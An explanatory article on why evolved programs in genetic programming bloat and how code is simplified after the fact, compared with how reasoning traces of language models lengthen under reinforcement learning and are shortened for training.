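# Simplifying evolved programs and compressing chains of thought after the fact

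## How evolved programs and chains of thought grow, and what shortening them changes

Genetic programming produces computer programs by artificial evolution. A computer generates a population of random programs, runs each one, breeds new programs from the better ones, and continues until one does its job well enough. Chains of thought are the reasoning texts that large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, write before they answer. Evolved programs and chains of thought both tend to grow longer than the task requires, and researchers have developed ways to shorten them after the fact. They remove code that does nothing from a finished program, and they delete, skip or summarise steps of a chain of thought, usually to train a model on the shorter text.

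### Breeding a small program

Poli, Langdon and McPhee (2008), in *A Field Guide to Genetic Programming*, work through a run small enough to check by hand. The aim is a program whose output matches x² + x + 1 for values of x between −1 and 1, built from x, random constants and the four operations of arithmetic. Genetic programming usually stores a program as a tree, with operations at the branching points and variables or constants at the tips. The run begins with four random trees, one of which looks like this:

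```
        −
       / \
      +   0
     / \
    x   1
```

The computer evaluates the tree from the bottom up, adding x and 1 and then subtracting 0 from the sum. The tree uses five nodes to compute x + 1, which needs only three.

Each program receives a fitness score, which here is an error, so lower is better. The computer runs the program at 21 evenly spaced values of x and adds up the distances between its outputs and the target. The tree above has an error of 7.7. The other three programs are 1 + x·x, with an error of 11.0; 2 + 0, with 17.98; and x·(−1 − (−2)), which simplifies to x, with 28.7. The algorithm then selects parents at random, with fitter programs more likely to be chosen. In the most common scheme, a tournament, it draws a few programs at random and takes the best of them, so even a mediocre program occasionally becomes a parent.

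New programs come mainly from mutation and crossover. Mutation replaces a randomly chosen subtree (a node with everything beneath it) with a randomly grown one. In the worked run, it turns 2 + 0 into x/x + 0, which equals 1 and lowers the error from 17.98 to 11.0. Crossover replaces a subtree in a copy of one parent with a copy of a subtree from the other. When x + 1, from the tree above, replaces one x in 1 + x·x, the child is 1 + (x + 1)·x. This equals the target, x² + x + 1, so the error drops to zero and the run stops. Poli and colleagues admit that finding a perfect solution after one generation is contrived. A real run typically has thousands of programs, crossover commonly produces about 90% of each new generation, and the run may not find an exact answer.

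Three of the four programs in the second generation still add or subtract a useless 0 inherited from the first. The 0 changes no output, so it does not lower fitness, and the procedure has no other test that could remove it. A part of an evolved program that does not affect its output is called an intron, a term borrowed from genetics. Much larger introns arise just as easily. In an expression such as 0·(…), the bracket can hold a thousand nodes and the product is still zero. Javed, Gobet and Lane (2022), in *Simplification of genetic programs*, give the example of a conditional that returns b whether or not a is positive, which random recombination can produce but hardly any human programmer would write.

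### Why programs bloat

In the early 1990s, researchers began to notice that the average program size in a run often stayed level for several generations and then climbed steeply with no matching gain in fitness, a pattern called bloat. Growth alone is not bloat, since a run starts from small random programs and a difficult problem may need a large one. The term is still used in much the same way. *On the Generalization Bounds of Symbolic Regression with Genetic Programming* (2026) describes bloat as size that keeps increasing after fitness on the training data has stopped improving. Bloated programs are slow to run and hard to read. They may also do worse on new data, because a search that allows larger programs chooses among more candidate formulas, which raises the risk that the winner merely fits chance patterns in the training set.

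Evolved programs can grow very large when nothing limits their size. Langdon and Banzhaf (2019), in *Faster Genetic Programming GPquick via multicore and Advanced Vector Extensions*, evolved populations of 48 trees for up to a million generations towards the polynomial x⁶ − 2x⁴ + x². A tree of 15 nodes can compute that polynomial exactly, as (x·x·x − x) multiplied by itself. The largest trees in these runs had almost 400 million nodes, and seven of the eleven runs ended because the server ran out of memory. In ten further runs with populations of 4,000, set to stop once a tree reached 15 million nodes, the error kept falling in hundreds or thousands of tiny steps as the trees grew. Bloat is usually defined as growth without significant return, but that definition doesn't specify how much improvement a million extra nodes must bring, so whether this growth counts as bloat depends on the threshold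 one chooses.

According to the protection hypothesis, one of the three oldest explanations of bloat, introns shield useful code. Crossover cuts a program at a random point, and a cut through working code usually does damage. If the program is mostly introns, the cut will probably land in one of them, and the child will work as well as its parent. Programs with more introns therefore leave more working offspring. Langdon and Banzhaf report that in earlier long runs, whole populations converged on trees with the same functional core near the root, surrounded by a large amount of ineffective code that differed from tree to tree.

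*Removal Bias* (Soule and Foster, 1998) proposes a separate cause of growth, an asymmetry between what crossover removes and what it inserts. A child is most likely to keep its parent's fitness when crossover removes an intron, and introns tend to sit low in the tree, where subtrees are small. The subtree inserted in the intron's place can be any size without affecting the output. Children that keep their parents' fitness are therefore larger than their parents on average.

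The remaining explanation for growth is that there are more long programs than short ones at any level of fitness. Beyond a certain size, the share of programs that reach a given fitness hardly changes with length, while the number of possible programs rises exponentially. Once a search stops finding improvements, it drifts among programs as good as the best so far, and most of those are long.

Soule and Heckendorn (2002), in *An Analysis of the Causes of Code Growth in Genetic Programming*, tested the three explanations against one another. Programs grew more when they added mutations of single nodes, as expected if padding protects against damage. They also found that crossover harmed fitness more when it removed larger branches, while the size of the added branch mattered much less. This fits removal bias and, in their view, seems to refute the drift explanation. Six years later, Poli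 and colleagues still saw no universally accepted theory. They described a newer candidate in which crossover keeps producing tiny programs that cannot solve anything, so the parents of each generation come disproportionately from the larger programs.

All of these accounts involve selection. Crossover alone removes as much code as it inserts, on average, so it doesn't change the mean program size. In *On the Nature of the Phenotype in Tree Genetic Programming*, Banzhaf and Bakurov (2024) recall Walter Tackett's early finding that programs grew in proportion to the selection pressure and did not bloat when the algorithm ignored fitness.

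### Reasoning written before the answer

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, and each token depends on all the tokens before it. If the model writes out intermediate steps first, those steps become part of the input for its answer. Quanta Magazine's *Is AI Reasoning Right for the Wrong Reasons?* (2026) dates the practice to 2022, when researchers found that showing a model examples of written-out reasoning, or just asking it to think step by step, improved its answers to simple logic and math problems. Since OpenAI's o1 in 2024, developers have trained models to write such reasoning without being asked. The reasoning text a model writes for one question is called a trace.

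Supervised fine-tuning trains a model to imitate given texts by adjusting its parameters, the billions of numbers that determine its behaviour, to make each next token in the texts more probable. This is called distillation when the texts were generated by another model, or by an earlier version of the same one; the model that generated them is the teacher and the model being trained is the student.

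Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards needs no texts to imitate. The model attempts problems that have checkable answers, and an automatic check scores each attempt, say 1 for right and 0 for wrong. A widespread version, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), samples a group of attempts at the same problem and judges each against the group's own average:

advantage = (reward − mean reward of the group) / standard deviation of the group's rewards

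Suppose two of eight attempts are right. The mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43, so each right attempt has an advantage of about +1.7 and each wrong one about −0.6. Training then makes the tokens of the right attempts more probable and those of the wrong attempts less probable. If all eight attempts are right or all eight are wrong, every advantage is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

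Two features of this arithmetic bear on length. The check looks only at the answer, so a trace of 4,000 tokens earns exactly what a trace of 1,000 tokens earns. And the advantage belongs to the attempt as a whole: every token in a successful trace gets the same encouragement, whether or not it helped. The original form of GRPO adds a bias of its own, because it averages the update over the length of each attempt. A wrong answer of 4,000 tokens thus receives only a quarter as much discouragement per token as a wrong answer of 1,000. (Among right answers the same averaging favours the short ones.)

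Traces do lengthen under such training, and part of the added length is useful. *On the Optimal Reasoning Length for RL-Trained Language Models* compares several methods of controlling length on mathematics and code. Accuracy rises with length up to an intermediate point and then declines. Yet the model's most frequent answer over many samples keeps becoming more accurate as traces lengthen, even where single-sample accuracy has stalled. Answers from longer traces also vary more from sample to sample. The extra tokens are not simply bloat here, because a user who takes a majority vote over many samples still benefits from them.

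Other evidence suggests that many steps in a chain of thought barely affect the answer. In a 2025 study from Northeastern University and Berkeley, reported by Quanta Magazine, 30% to 60% of leading open models' reasoning steps on mathematics questions had minimal influence on their answers.

*Towards a Typology of Strange LLM Chains-of-Thought* (1a3orn, 2025) suggests one reason why training might leave such steps in place. If a model happens to repeat a word pointlessly after good reasoning in a few successful attempts, training reinforces the reasoning and the repetition together, making them more likely to occur together again. 1a3orn compares the result to an evolutionary spandrel, a trait that arises as a by-product of another trait and serves no purpose of its own. This explanation is a conjecture, one of six that the essay offers for why traces become strange.

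The essay *Vestigial reasoning in RL* makes the same argument, likening useless reasoning to the vestigial organs that natural selection leaves behind. It tested a model that had learned through reinforcement learning to judge loan applications by a hidden rule, such as one based on the applicant's nationality. The model followed the rule in 99.5% of cases. When it had to answer immediately, without reasoning, it still followed the rule in 73.6% of cases, or 81.3% when the instructions no longer asked for reasoning. The essay attributes the drop to the unfamiliar situation. That may be right, but a drop of 18 to 26 points is considerable when there are only two possible answers, and the test cannot rule out that reasoning helped the model follow the rule on some applications.

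Both essays draw their comparison from biology. Neither extends it to bloat in genetic programming, so that extension is an interpretation. *LLM-Meta-SR* (2025) applies the term "code bloat" to programs that a language model writes during an evolutionary search, and counters it with a line limit in the prompt and selection for shorter code. However, the term there does not cover the model's reasoning.

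Hitchhiking seems the soundest parallel between evolved programs and chains of thought. Banzhaf and Bakurov use the term for useless pieces of code that spread through a population because they are attached to useful ones, which Tackett demonstrated in tree-based genetic programming. A pointless sentence in a successful trace spreads in much the same way. The parallel with introns is weaker. An intron by definition has no effect on the output, but a meaningless token may still contribute because each additional token gives the model another round of computation. In a 2024 New York University experiment described by Quanta Magazine, strings of dots could replace a readable chain of thought.

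### Exact and approximate, offline and online

In genetic programming, simplification means editing a program to make it smaller. Javed and colleagues distinguish it from other remedies for bloat, such as size limits and penalties, which discourage large programs but leave each program's structure intact. Exact simplification leaves the output unchanged on every input. For example, it can rewrite (x + 1) − 0 as x + 1, or replace the five nodes of x·(−1 − (−2)) with a single x. Approximate simplification may change the output on some inputs. If a program adds 0.000001 to a quantity that is usually around 300 million, removing the addition will rarely make a noticeable difference.

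The literature does not always follow the strict distinction between exact and approximate simplification. Javed and colleagues count numerical simplification as exact, although it deletes subtrees whose measured contribution falls below a threshold. A contribution that is negligible on the training examples may be large on some other input, so by the strict definition such deletions are approximate. Banzhaf and Bakurov distinguish the two by whether behaviour changes, but they also compare outputs on a finite set of training examples. Such a comparison shows only that two expressions agree on the inputs compared, whereas algebra can prove that they agree on every input.

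The timing of simplification matters as much as the method. Offline simplification works on the finished program after a run, as John Koza, the founder of the field, did when he edited his successful programs. Online simplification alters members of the population during the run, and the altered programs become parents. Banzhaf and Bakurov describe the contrast as observing versus intervening, and they count even mid-run simplification as offline if the smaller copy does not go back into the population. Someone who wants a readable result needs to simplify only a few final programs, which takes little computing time. Someone who wants to limit bloat has to intervene repeatedly, which takes more computing time and can change the course of the search, sometimes leading it to a dead end.

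### Editing a product and editing a sample

People use the program that a run of genetic programming produces. Deleting the "− 0" from the tree at the beginning leaves a three-node tree that can replace the five-node tree wherever anyone runs it, with no other changes.

A trace is one output of a model, written for one question, and people go on to use the model rather than the trace. Shortening a trace leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so the model will write at full length again on the next question. If the shortened trace goes back into the model as input, it can influence only that one answer. The saving carries over to new questions only if the model is trained to write shorter traces. In *Correct, Concise and Complete*, for example, Rakotonirina, Pang and colleagues fine-tune a model on selected or reformatted traces and then apply reinforcement learning with a length penalty,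 which lowers the reward for longer responses.

The definitions from genetic programming only partly fit traces, and what follows is again inference from how the two kinds of system work. Exact simplification has no real counterpart in traces. Every token in a trace is used to compute every later token, so deleting any token can change the probabilities of what comes next, if only slightly. All shortening of traces is therefore approximate, and the question is how much it changes.

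To check a shortened program, one compares its outputs before and after the edit. A shortened trace needs two checks, one of the text and one of the model trained on thousands of such texts. Finding that the text still leads to the right answer on its original question doesn't tell us much about the trained model. That model may learn to leave out steps on easy questions and then leave them out on hard ones, where it needs them. It may also learn to do within a single step what the old model spelled out in several, so that a text too terse for the old model is sufficient for the new one.

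The distinction between offline and online carries over more easily. Fine-tuning a model on shortened traces resembles offline simplification if the model is then released, and online simplification if reinforcement learning then resumes, because selection acts again on the edited result. Even in the offline case, a simplified program keeps its length, while a fine-tuned model writes a new trace for every question, and the length of that trace depends on the question.

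## Removing program code that cannot affect the output

The easiest code to remove from an evolved program is code that never runs. A conditional runs only one of its two branches at a time, so if its condition always has the same result, the other branch never runs and its contents don't matter. Jackson (2009), in *The identification and exploitation of dormancy in genetic programming*, calls a node dormant if it does not run on any of the test cases used to measure the program's fitness.

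### Unvisited code

Jackson finds dormant nodes by giving each program a visit tree, a second tree of the same shape whose nodes all start as unvisited. Whenever a program node runs during the fitness evaluation, the system marks its counterpart in the visit tree as visited. A node still unvisited after the last test case is dormant, and so is everything beneath it, because the program evaluates an operation's arguments only when it runs that operation. The method adds little computation, since the program has to run anyway. Simply deleting a dormant subtree would leave the operation above it short an argument, but any single variable or constant can take the subtree's place, because the program never reaches it.

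Dormant code can make up most of a population. In one run that evolved programs to steer an artificial ant along a trail of food, the population grew from 19,000 nodes at generation 10 to 196,000 at generation 50, while the number of nodes that ran stayed near 12,600. By the end, 93% of the code was dormant. In 20 such runs, the final share was always at least 75%.

However, these figures come from a single trail. A branch may be dormant only because the situation it handles never arises on this trail, and removing it would change the ant's behaviour on a trail where that situation does arise. By the strict definition, removing dormant nodes is exact simplification only if the test cases cover every possible input, although Javed and colleagues class it as exact. Jackson defines dormancy relative to a fixed set of cases and warns that unexecuted paths may become active if the cases change.

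One of Jackson's test problems, the 6-multiplexer, does cover every input. A multiplexer is a circuit that uses some of its input bits as an address to choose which of the others to output. This one has two address bits, A0 and A1, and four data bits, D0 to D3, which gives only 64 possible inputs, and the fitness evaluation tries them all. Here Jackson also draws conclusions from the fact that a subtree was never visited. The system evaluates AND and OR from left to right and skips the second argument when the first already settles the result. If the second argument of an AND is dormant, the first must have been false every time, so 0 can replace the whole AND. Likewise, 1 can replace an OR whose second argument is dormant. One evolved program had 15 nodes:

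```
(OR (OR (AND A1 (OR (OR A1 D2) D0))
        (AND (AND D1 A1) D3))
    D2)
```

The program's dormant nodes are the D2 on the first line, D0 and D3. Each is a single node, so replacing it with another would not make the program smaller. But since D0 is dormant, the OR around it must be 1 whenever the program reaches that OR, and since D3 is dormant, the AND around it must be 0 whenever the program reaches that AND. Substituting these values gives (OR (OR (AND A1 1) 0) D2). Since A1 AND 1 is A1, and A1 OR 0 is A1, this simplifies to (OR A1 D2), which has three nodes.

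The subtree (OR (OR A1 D2) D0) always gives 1 in this program because the program reaches it only when A1 is 1. On its own, the subtree gives 0 when all three bits are 0, so a rule applied to the subtree alone would have to leave it unchanged.

Across 100 runs, the procedure shortened successful programs by 40% on average, and shortened one from 716 nodes to 20. When runs continued for all 50 generations, it shortened the programs in the final populations by 85% on average. Bloat probably explains much of the difference, because the successful programs came from runs that stopped at the first solution and so had less time to accumulate useless code.

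### Algebraic rules and hashing

A formula made only of arithmetic has no branches to skip, so every node runs and marking visited nodes finds nothing to remove. Wong and Zhang (2006), in *Algebraic Simplification of GP Programs During Evolution*, instead use algebraic rules such as A × 0 → 0 and A − A → 0. Their algorithm works upward from the leaves of the tree, visiting each node once. If a node and its neighbours match a rule, the algorithm replaces them with the simpler form.

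The useless conditional from the previous section can serve as an example within a slightly larger program:

| Rule applied | Program | Nodes |
|---|---|---|
| (none yet) | (+ (* x 0) (if (positive a) b b)) | 9 |
| A × 0 → 0 | (+ 0 (if (positive a) b b)) | 7 |
| if A then B else B → B | (+ 0 b) | 3 |
| 0 + A → A | b | 1 |

The addition at the root matches no rule until simplifying the code beneath it reduces it to 0 + b, so the algorithm works from the leaves upward.

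The rule for the conditional applies only if the two branches are equal. Comparing symbols shows that b equals b, but not that x + y equals y + x. Wong and Zhang therefore give every subtree a number, called a hash, and treat subtrees with the same hash as equal. They choose a prime p, assign each variable a random whole number below p, and carry out the program's arithmetic on these numbers, keeping only remainders after division by p. With p = 17, x = 3 and y = 5, both sums have the hash 8. Fractions can also be hashed, because every number except 0 has a reciprocal in this arithmetic. For example, 0.6 is 6/10, and the reciprocal of 10 is 12, since 10 × 12 = 120 leaves a remainder of 1. The hash of 0.6 is therefore the remainder of 6 × 12 = 72, which is 4.

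The hash of a subtree follows from the hashes of its children, so the same upward pass can compute it. Hashing can detect that (wx − xy + (w − y)y)/(x² − y²) equals (w − y)/(x − y), although the two look different.

Two different expressions can also share a hash by accident, and the algorithm may then delete code that matters. This would happen often with p = 17, but Wong and Zhang use a p of just over a billion, so it is very rare. No choice of p can prevent a second, systematic kind of false match, which comes from how they hash conditionals. They define the hash of "if A is negative then B, else C" as A/B + C, which is also the hash of the ordinary expression A/B + C. The algorithm would therefore treat the two as equal and replace their difference with 0.

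The rules can also be inexact. Genetic programming systems often redefine division so that dividing by zero doesn't crash the program, and in Wong and Zhang's system it returns 0. So A/A is 0 when A is 0, but one of their rules replaces A/A with 1. Algebraic simplification is exact only if every rule holds for the operations as the system implements them.

When Wong and Zhang simplified every program in every generation, the average program size fell by 21% to 32% on four tasks. Those figures include the effect of simplification on later generations, so they don't measure how much the rules remove from a finished program.

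### Keeping every equivalent form

A single pass discards the old form of an expression whenever it writes a new one, so an early step can rule out a better one later. Olivetti de França and Kronberger (2023), in *Reducing Overparameterization of Symbolic Regression Models with Equality Saturation*, illustrate this with the expression a(bx + cy)/d, where x and y are variables and the other letters are numbers. For 6(2x + 5y)/3, multiplying out the bracket first gives (12x + 30y)/3. Their example has no rule for dividing a sum term by term, so simplification stops there, with three numbers. Dividing 6 by 3 first gives 2(2x + 5y) and then 4x + 10y, which has only two numbers.

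Equality saturation avoids the problem by keeping every form in an equality graph, or e-graph, which groups equivalent expressions into classes. Each operation in the graph points to classes rather than to particular expressions, so a small graph can represent a vast number of complete expressions.

Suppose the graph starts with 1·x + x, and the rules are 1·a → a and a + a → 2·a. The first rule puts x into the same class as 1·x. Both arguments of the addition are now in the same class, so the second rule applies and adds 2·x to the class of the whole expression. The graph now contains 1·x + x, x + x, 2·x and endless variants such as 2·(1·x). When no rule can add anything new, the graph is saturated, and the algorithm extracts the expression with the lowest cost. Olivetti de França and Kronberger assign a cost of 5 to each number and 1 to every other node. The total is 3 for x + x and 7 for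 2·x, so the algorithm would choose x + x.

This simplification method penalises numbers more heavily than other parts of a formula because it is meant for symbolic regression, which searches for a formula that fits a set of data. Many systems tune the numbers in each formula, called its parameters, in a separate optimisation step, and redundant parameters can make this step slow and unstable. One formula from Operon, a genetic programming system, had ten parameters. Ordinary algebraic simplification reduced these to four, but three were enough.

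Olivetti de França and Kronberger ran six genetic programming systems 30 times on each of two benchmark functions and simplified the best formula from each run. On the first function, equality saturation removed up to half of the parameters, with the largest reductions for Operon, EPLEX and PySR. It rarely shortened the formulas from GP-GOMEA, a system that favours small solutions. SymPy, a widely used algebra library, sometimes returned more parameters than it was given, because its designers defined simplicity differently. These figures count parameters, not nodes, so they don't measure how much shorter the formulas became overall.

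The paper describes its method as reaching the minimum number of parameters "with a high probability", but in eight of the twelve combinations of system and function, fewer than half of the formulas that started above the minimum reached it. The share ranged from 19% to 76%. The minimum is a numerical estimate of how many parameters have independent effects. Most of the simplified formulas came close to it, often with just one parameter too many.

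One reason for the shortfall may be that the graph doesn't always saturate. Equality saturation covers every order of the rules only if it runs until nothing new appears, and some rule sets make the graph grow exponentially. The 2023 experiments therefore limited the process to 30 rounds of at most 2,500 operations each and ran it twice on every formula, which took 178 milliseconds per formula on average. *Equality Graphs and Symbolic Regression* (Olivetti de Franca and Kronberger, 2026) describes newer safeguards, including a cap on the number of classes and an option to apply a rule only when it merges existing classes. Both make growth less likely but may miss some equivalent forms.

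Keeping every form doesn't protect against a false rule either. As printed, the 2023 rule list turns x/a + y/b into (x + y/(ab))/a. With a = 2 and the other letters equal to 1, this changes the value from 1.5 to 0.75. The rule may be a misprint, and it would hardly affect the parameter counts, but simplifying a program with it would not preserve the program's output.

More recent work uses equality saturation to recognise duplicates as well as to shorten formulas. *The Inefficiency of Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression* (2024) generates all formulas of up to 12 nodes within a restricted language and converts them to a standard form, so that equivalent formulas become identical. The search algorithm in *Improving Genetic Programming for Symbolic Regression with Equality Graphs* (2025) stores every formula it has visited in an e-graph, so that crossover and mutation can avoid producing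 equivalents of earlier formulas. *EGG-SR* applies the same idea to searches that use reinforcement learning or large language models.

### Marking instructions backwards

In linear genetic programming, a program is a list of instructions rather than a tree. Each instruction reads one or two registers, which are numbered memory cells, and writes its result to a register. In the following program, r0 holds the input x at the start and the output at the end:

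```
1  r1 := r0 + 2
2  r2 := r1 * r1
3  r1 := r2 - 7
4  r1 := r0 * 5
5  r0 := r2 + r1
6  r2 := r0 - 1
```

A single backward pass finds the instructions that can affect the output. The algorithm keeps a list of needed registers, which at first contains only r0. Line 6 writes to r2, which is not on the list, so the algorithm leaves it unmarked. Line 5 writes to r0, so the algorithm marks it as effective and replaces r0 on the list with the registers that line 5 reads, r1 and r2. Line 4 writes to r1, which is now on the list, so the algorithm marks the line and replaces r1 with r0. Line 3 also writes to r1, but line 4 overwrites that value before anything reads it, so line 3 stays unmarked. Lines 2 and 1 are effective. The four marked lines compute (x + 2)² + 5x, as the original six do.

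If an effective instruction runs only under some condition, the algorithm also marks the condition and keeps the instruction's destination register on the list. This is necessary because when the instruction doesn't run, the program uses the older value in that register.

Unlike visit marking, this pass doesn't use test cases. It follows the connections between registers, which are the same for every input, so removing the unmarked lines is exact in the strict sense. The pass is also fast because it goes through the program once, whereas a fitness evaluation runs the program on every test case.

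Linear genetic programming systems can evaluate a program without running its ineffective instructions, called introns. The system copies the effective instructions, runs the copy on the test cases and assigns the resulting fitness to the full program. If 80% of the instructions are ineffective, the copy executes a fifth as many. The full program stays in the population with its introns, so this simplification is offline and doesn't change the course of evolution.

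Jackson speeds up the evolution of tree-based programs without changing its course. If crossover replaces a dormant subtree, meaning one that never ran during the parent's fitness tests, the child must behave like its parent on those tests, so the system can copy the parent's fitness instead of running the child. With this shortcut, 100 runs of the ant problem took 48 seconds instead of 136.

### What exact methods miss

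Banzhaf and Bakurov point out that bloat in linear programs is mainly structural, meaning that the useless code has no connection to the output. In trees, it is mostly semantic. Every node connects to the root, so a backward pass would mark them all, and whether a node affects the output depends on the values the program computes.

Rules that look only at neighbouring nodes miss some code that is useless on every input. Suppose a program tests whether x is greater than 5 and, if so, tests whether x is greater than 0. The "else" branch of the second test can never run, but recognising this requires comparing the two conditions, which may be far apart in the tree. Visit marking would show that the branch was not visited, but not whether it can never run or the test cases just didn't reach it. Jackson notes that for programs with loops or recursion, it may be impossible to determine whether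 some code is an intron.

Other introns have no effect only because the computer rounds its results. In (x − 2)/exp(exp(20)), the divisor is so large that the computer returns 0 for practically any x. Algebraic simplification cannot replace the expression with 0, because mathematically it equals 0 only when x is 2.

Other code is useless only on the inputs the program is given. In the product (x + y)·(x − y), the sum has no effect if x and y are equal in every test case. Visit marking counts the sum as active because it runs each time, and no algebraic rule can remove it, since the product is not 0 in general. An exact method has to keep such code. Finding it requires comparing the program's behaviour with and without it.

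## Removing program code by testing whether behaviour changes

If x and y are equal in every training case, running the program on those cases shows that (x + y)·(x − y) is always 0, so a single 0 can replace its seven nodes. The shorter program may be wrong when x and y differ. Approximate simplification removes more code at the risk of such errors. How often it does harm depends on what a method compares before and after an edit, and on how large a difference it allows.

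### Dropping negligible contributions

Numerical simplification deletes parts of a program that contribute almost nothing to the operation directly above them, such as 0.000001 when it is added to 300 million. In *Numerical Simplification for Bloat Control and Analysis of Building Blocks*, Kinzett, Johnston and Zhang compare it to lossy compression, which shrinks a file by discarding detail that hardly anyone would miss.

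In their version, each node keeps track of the smallest and largest values it produces while the system measures the program's fitness. Like visit marking, this adds little computation. The algorithm then works upward through the tree and applies two tests, usually with a tolerance of 0.001:

- A constant replaces a subtree if the subtree's values vary by less than 0.001 times its own smallest absolute value. A subtree that ranges from 2.0000 to 2.0015 varies by 0.0015, which is less than 0.002, so it becomes 2.00075.
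- An addition or subtraction loses one of its arguments if that argument varies by less than 0.001 times the smallest absolute value of the result. Suppose the result lies between −10.0 and −7.3, and one argument between 0.020 and 0.027. The argument varies by 0.007, which is less than 0.0073, so the algorithm deletes it.

The second test measures how much an argument varies and ignores its size. In the example, the deletion changes the result by roughly 0.2% to 0.4%, although the tolerance is 0.1%. Taken literally, the test would also delete an added constant of 5, because the constant doesn't vary. Kinzett and colleagues give the first test precedence, which presumably prevents this.

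Both tests also check only one level up, so they can remove code that matters further up. In (300,000,000 + b) − 300,000,000, a tiny b is negligible in the sum, but it is the entire result of the subtraction. Kinzett and colleagues accept such cases because the local check is fast.

They tried the method on three tasks, classifying images of coins, chemical measurements of wines and photographs of faces. Simplifying the population every fourth generation made the coin programs about 40% smaller on average, with little change in the error on new images. Algebraic rules reduced their size by about the same amount. Numerical simplification had a small advantage in some settings of the other two tasks. Like Wong and Zhang's figures, these include the effect of simplification on later generations.

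### Testing the error of the whole program

Rockett (2020) argues in *Pruning of genetic programming trees using permutation tests* that nobody has a principled way to choose such thresholds. One earlier method needed six, and suitable values may differ from problem to problem. If the rule is based on the smallest and largest values, a single outlier can also make a useless subtree look variable.

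Rockett's alternative takes the best tree from a finished run and 20 validation examples that the run did not train on. It records the tree's squared error on each example. It then replaces each subtree in turn with a constant, the average of that subtree's outputs, and records the modified tree's squared error on each example.

A permutation test checks whether the modified tree is worse than the original by more than chance would explain. It pools the 40 errors, splits them at random into two groups of 20 and records the difference between the groups. Repeating this 10,000 times shows how large a difference chance alone tends to produce. The subtree stays only if the modified tree's errors are higher by a margin that chance would produce less than 5% of the time, with an adjustment for the number of subtrees tested. Otherwise the constant replaces it. Because the test compares the error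 of the whole tree, it also covers cases like the subtraction above, where a contribution that looks negligible one level up turns out to matter.

The procedure deletes code unless there is evidence against the deletion, and 20 examples don't provide much evidence, so it may delete a subtree that makes a real but modest contribution. Rockett recognises that a wrong deletion is worse than a missed one, and chose the adjustment for multiple tests with that in mind.

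The procedure found few approximate simplifications. Rockett applied it to ten functions of one variable, with 1,000 runs per setting and size limits from 16 to 256 nodes. The median tree shrank by about 20%. For one function with a limit of 128 nodes, the median size fell from 126 to 97 nodes, and a few trees shrank to about 40. The median deleted subtree had three nodes, typically x − x or an operation on two constants, although a few deleted subtrees had more than a hundred.

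The test results implied that more than 95% of the deletions left the tree's responses exactly unchanged, so an algebraic rule could in principle have made them. Rockett had expected many of them to be approximate. The main exception was a function with so many peaks and troughs that evolution sometimes found nothing better than a constant. For this function, with the smallest size limit, only about half of the deletions larger than three nodes were exact.

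Since the test is lenient, the rarity of approximate deletions suggests that these trees contained little code that was nearly constant. It is weaker evidence about other kinds of redundancy. For example, substituting a constant cannot simplify (x + y) − y to x, because no part of the expression is constant.

Rockett also measured the trees' errors on 1,000 new examples. For 58% to 100% of the pruned trees, depending on the setting, the error did not change. Whether it rose or fell for the rest depended on how well evolution had fitted the tree. With 20 training examples there was usually no clear tendency, but at the largest size limit the error rose more often than it fell on two of the three functions reported in detail. With 100 training examples, it fell more often than it rose in every setting for these functions, and significantly so for all three at the two largest limits. Rockett's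 explanation is that pruning simplifies the tree it is given, so pruning a poorly fitted tree produces a simpler version of a poor approximation.

Because only the few approximate deletions change the error, Rockett suggests that a cautious user should accept only deletions that leave the outputs unchanged apart from rounding. This check requires neither random shuffling nor algebraic rules.

### Replacing a subtree with a smaller one

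Banzhaf and Bakurov use a check of this kind but allow replacements other than constants. They distinguish a program's genotype, the tree that crossover and mutation act on, from its phenotype, the part that determines its behaviour. To extract the phenotype, they replace subtrees of the genotype with smaller subtrees from the same program that produce the same outputs. Javed and colleagues describe an earlier method that took replacements from a set of simple ready-made trees.

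While measuring fitness, their system stores the outputs of every subtree on all the training examples. It measures the distance between the outputs of each pair of subtrees and lists the pairs whose distance is zero to five decimal places. It then replaces the largest subtree on the list with the smallest subtree that has the same outputs, and removes the old subtree and everything inside it from the list. It repeats this until the list is empty.

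For example, if a program contains x + x + x on one branch and 3·x on another, the algorithm replaces the five nodes of the first with a copy of the three nodes of the second. It can also reduce (x + y) − y to x. Starting with the largest subtree saves work because the algorithm avoids simplifying the inside of a subtree that it then removes.

The simplified program is called the "exact phenotype", although it matches the original only on the training examples and up to rounding. In about 1% of cases, rounding errors accumulated in a large tree and made the two programs' outputs differ even on the training examples.

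For approximate phenotypes, a parameter t loosens the condition. Two subtrees count as equivalent if the distance between their outputs is within the t-th percentile of all such distances in the tree. With t = 10, the closest tenth of all pairs qualify. This avoids choosing a threshold in the units of each problem, but it doesn't limit the error. A tree of 100 nodes has 4,950 pairs of subtrees, so even t = 2.5 admits about 124 of them, however far apart their outputs are.

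Banzhaf and Bakurov evolved programs without a size limit on five real data sets, including ones on house prices and concrete strength. On average, exact phenotypes were two to three times smaller than the full trees, a much larger reduction than Rockett's 20%. The wider choice of replacements and the lack of a size limit probably each explain part of the difference, but the experiments differ in too many ways to say how much each contributes.

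Approximate phenotypes were 10 to 20 times smaller than the full trees, but much of that reduction came from removing useful code. The full programs kept improving during evolution, while the coarser approximations of the best programs showed practically no progress. In one run, the exact phenotype of a good program left out only a subtree that the program multiplied by zero. The approximation with t = 2.5 left out the same subtree, but with t = 5, 10 or 20 the whole program was reduced to a single node, which was of little use.

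Oddly, approximation reduced the population's typical error. This is probably because many programs in a population make extreme predictions, and cutting such a program down to a node or two makes its predictions less extreme. This benefit doesn't help someone who wants to simplify the best program.

### Random deletion in Push programs

Push is a programming language designed for evolving programs. Its instructions take their arguments from stacks, one for each data type, and an instruction does nothing if the stacks hold too few arguments. Any sequence of instructions is therefore a valid program, so a program remains valid after any of its instructions are deleted, which is not true of programs represented as trees.

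Helmuth, McPhee and colleagues (2017), in *Improving Generalization of Evolved Programs through Automatic Simplification*, shorten Push programs by hill climbing, a search that tries small random changes and keeps those that pass a test:

```
original_errors = the program's error on each training case
repeat 10,000 times:
    candidate = a copy of the program with a small random deletion
    candidate_errors = the candidate's error on each training case
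    if candidate_errors = original_errors:
        program = candidate
return program
```

The errors have to match case by case, so an equal total is not enough.

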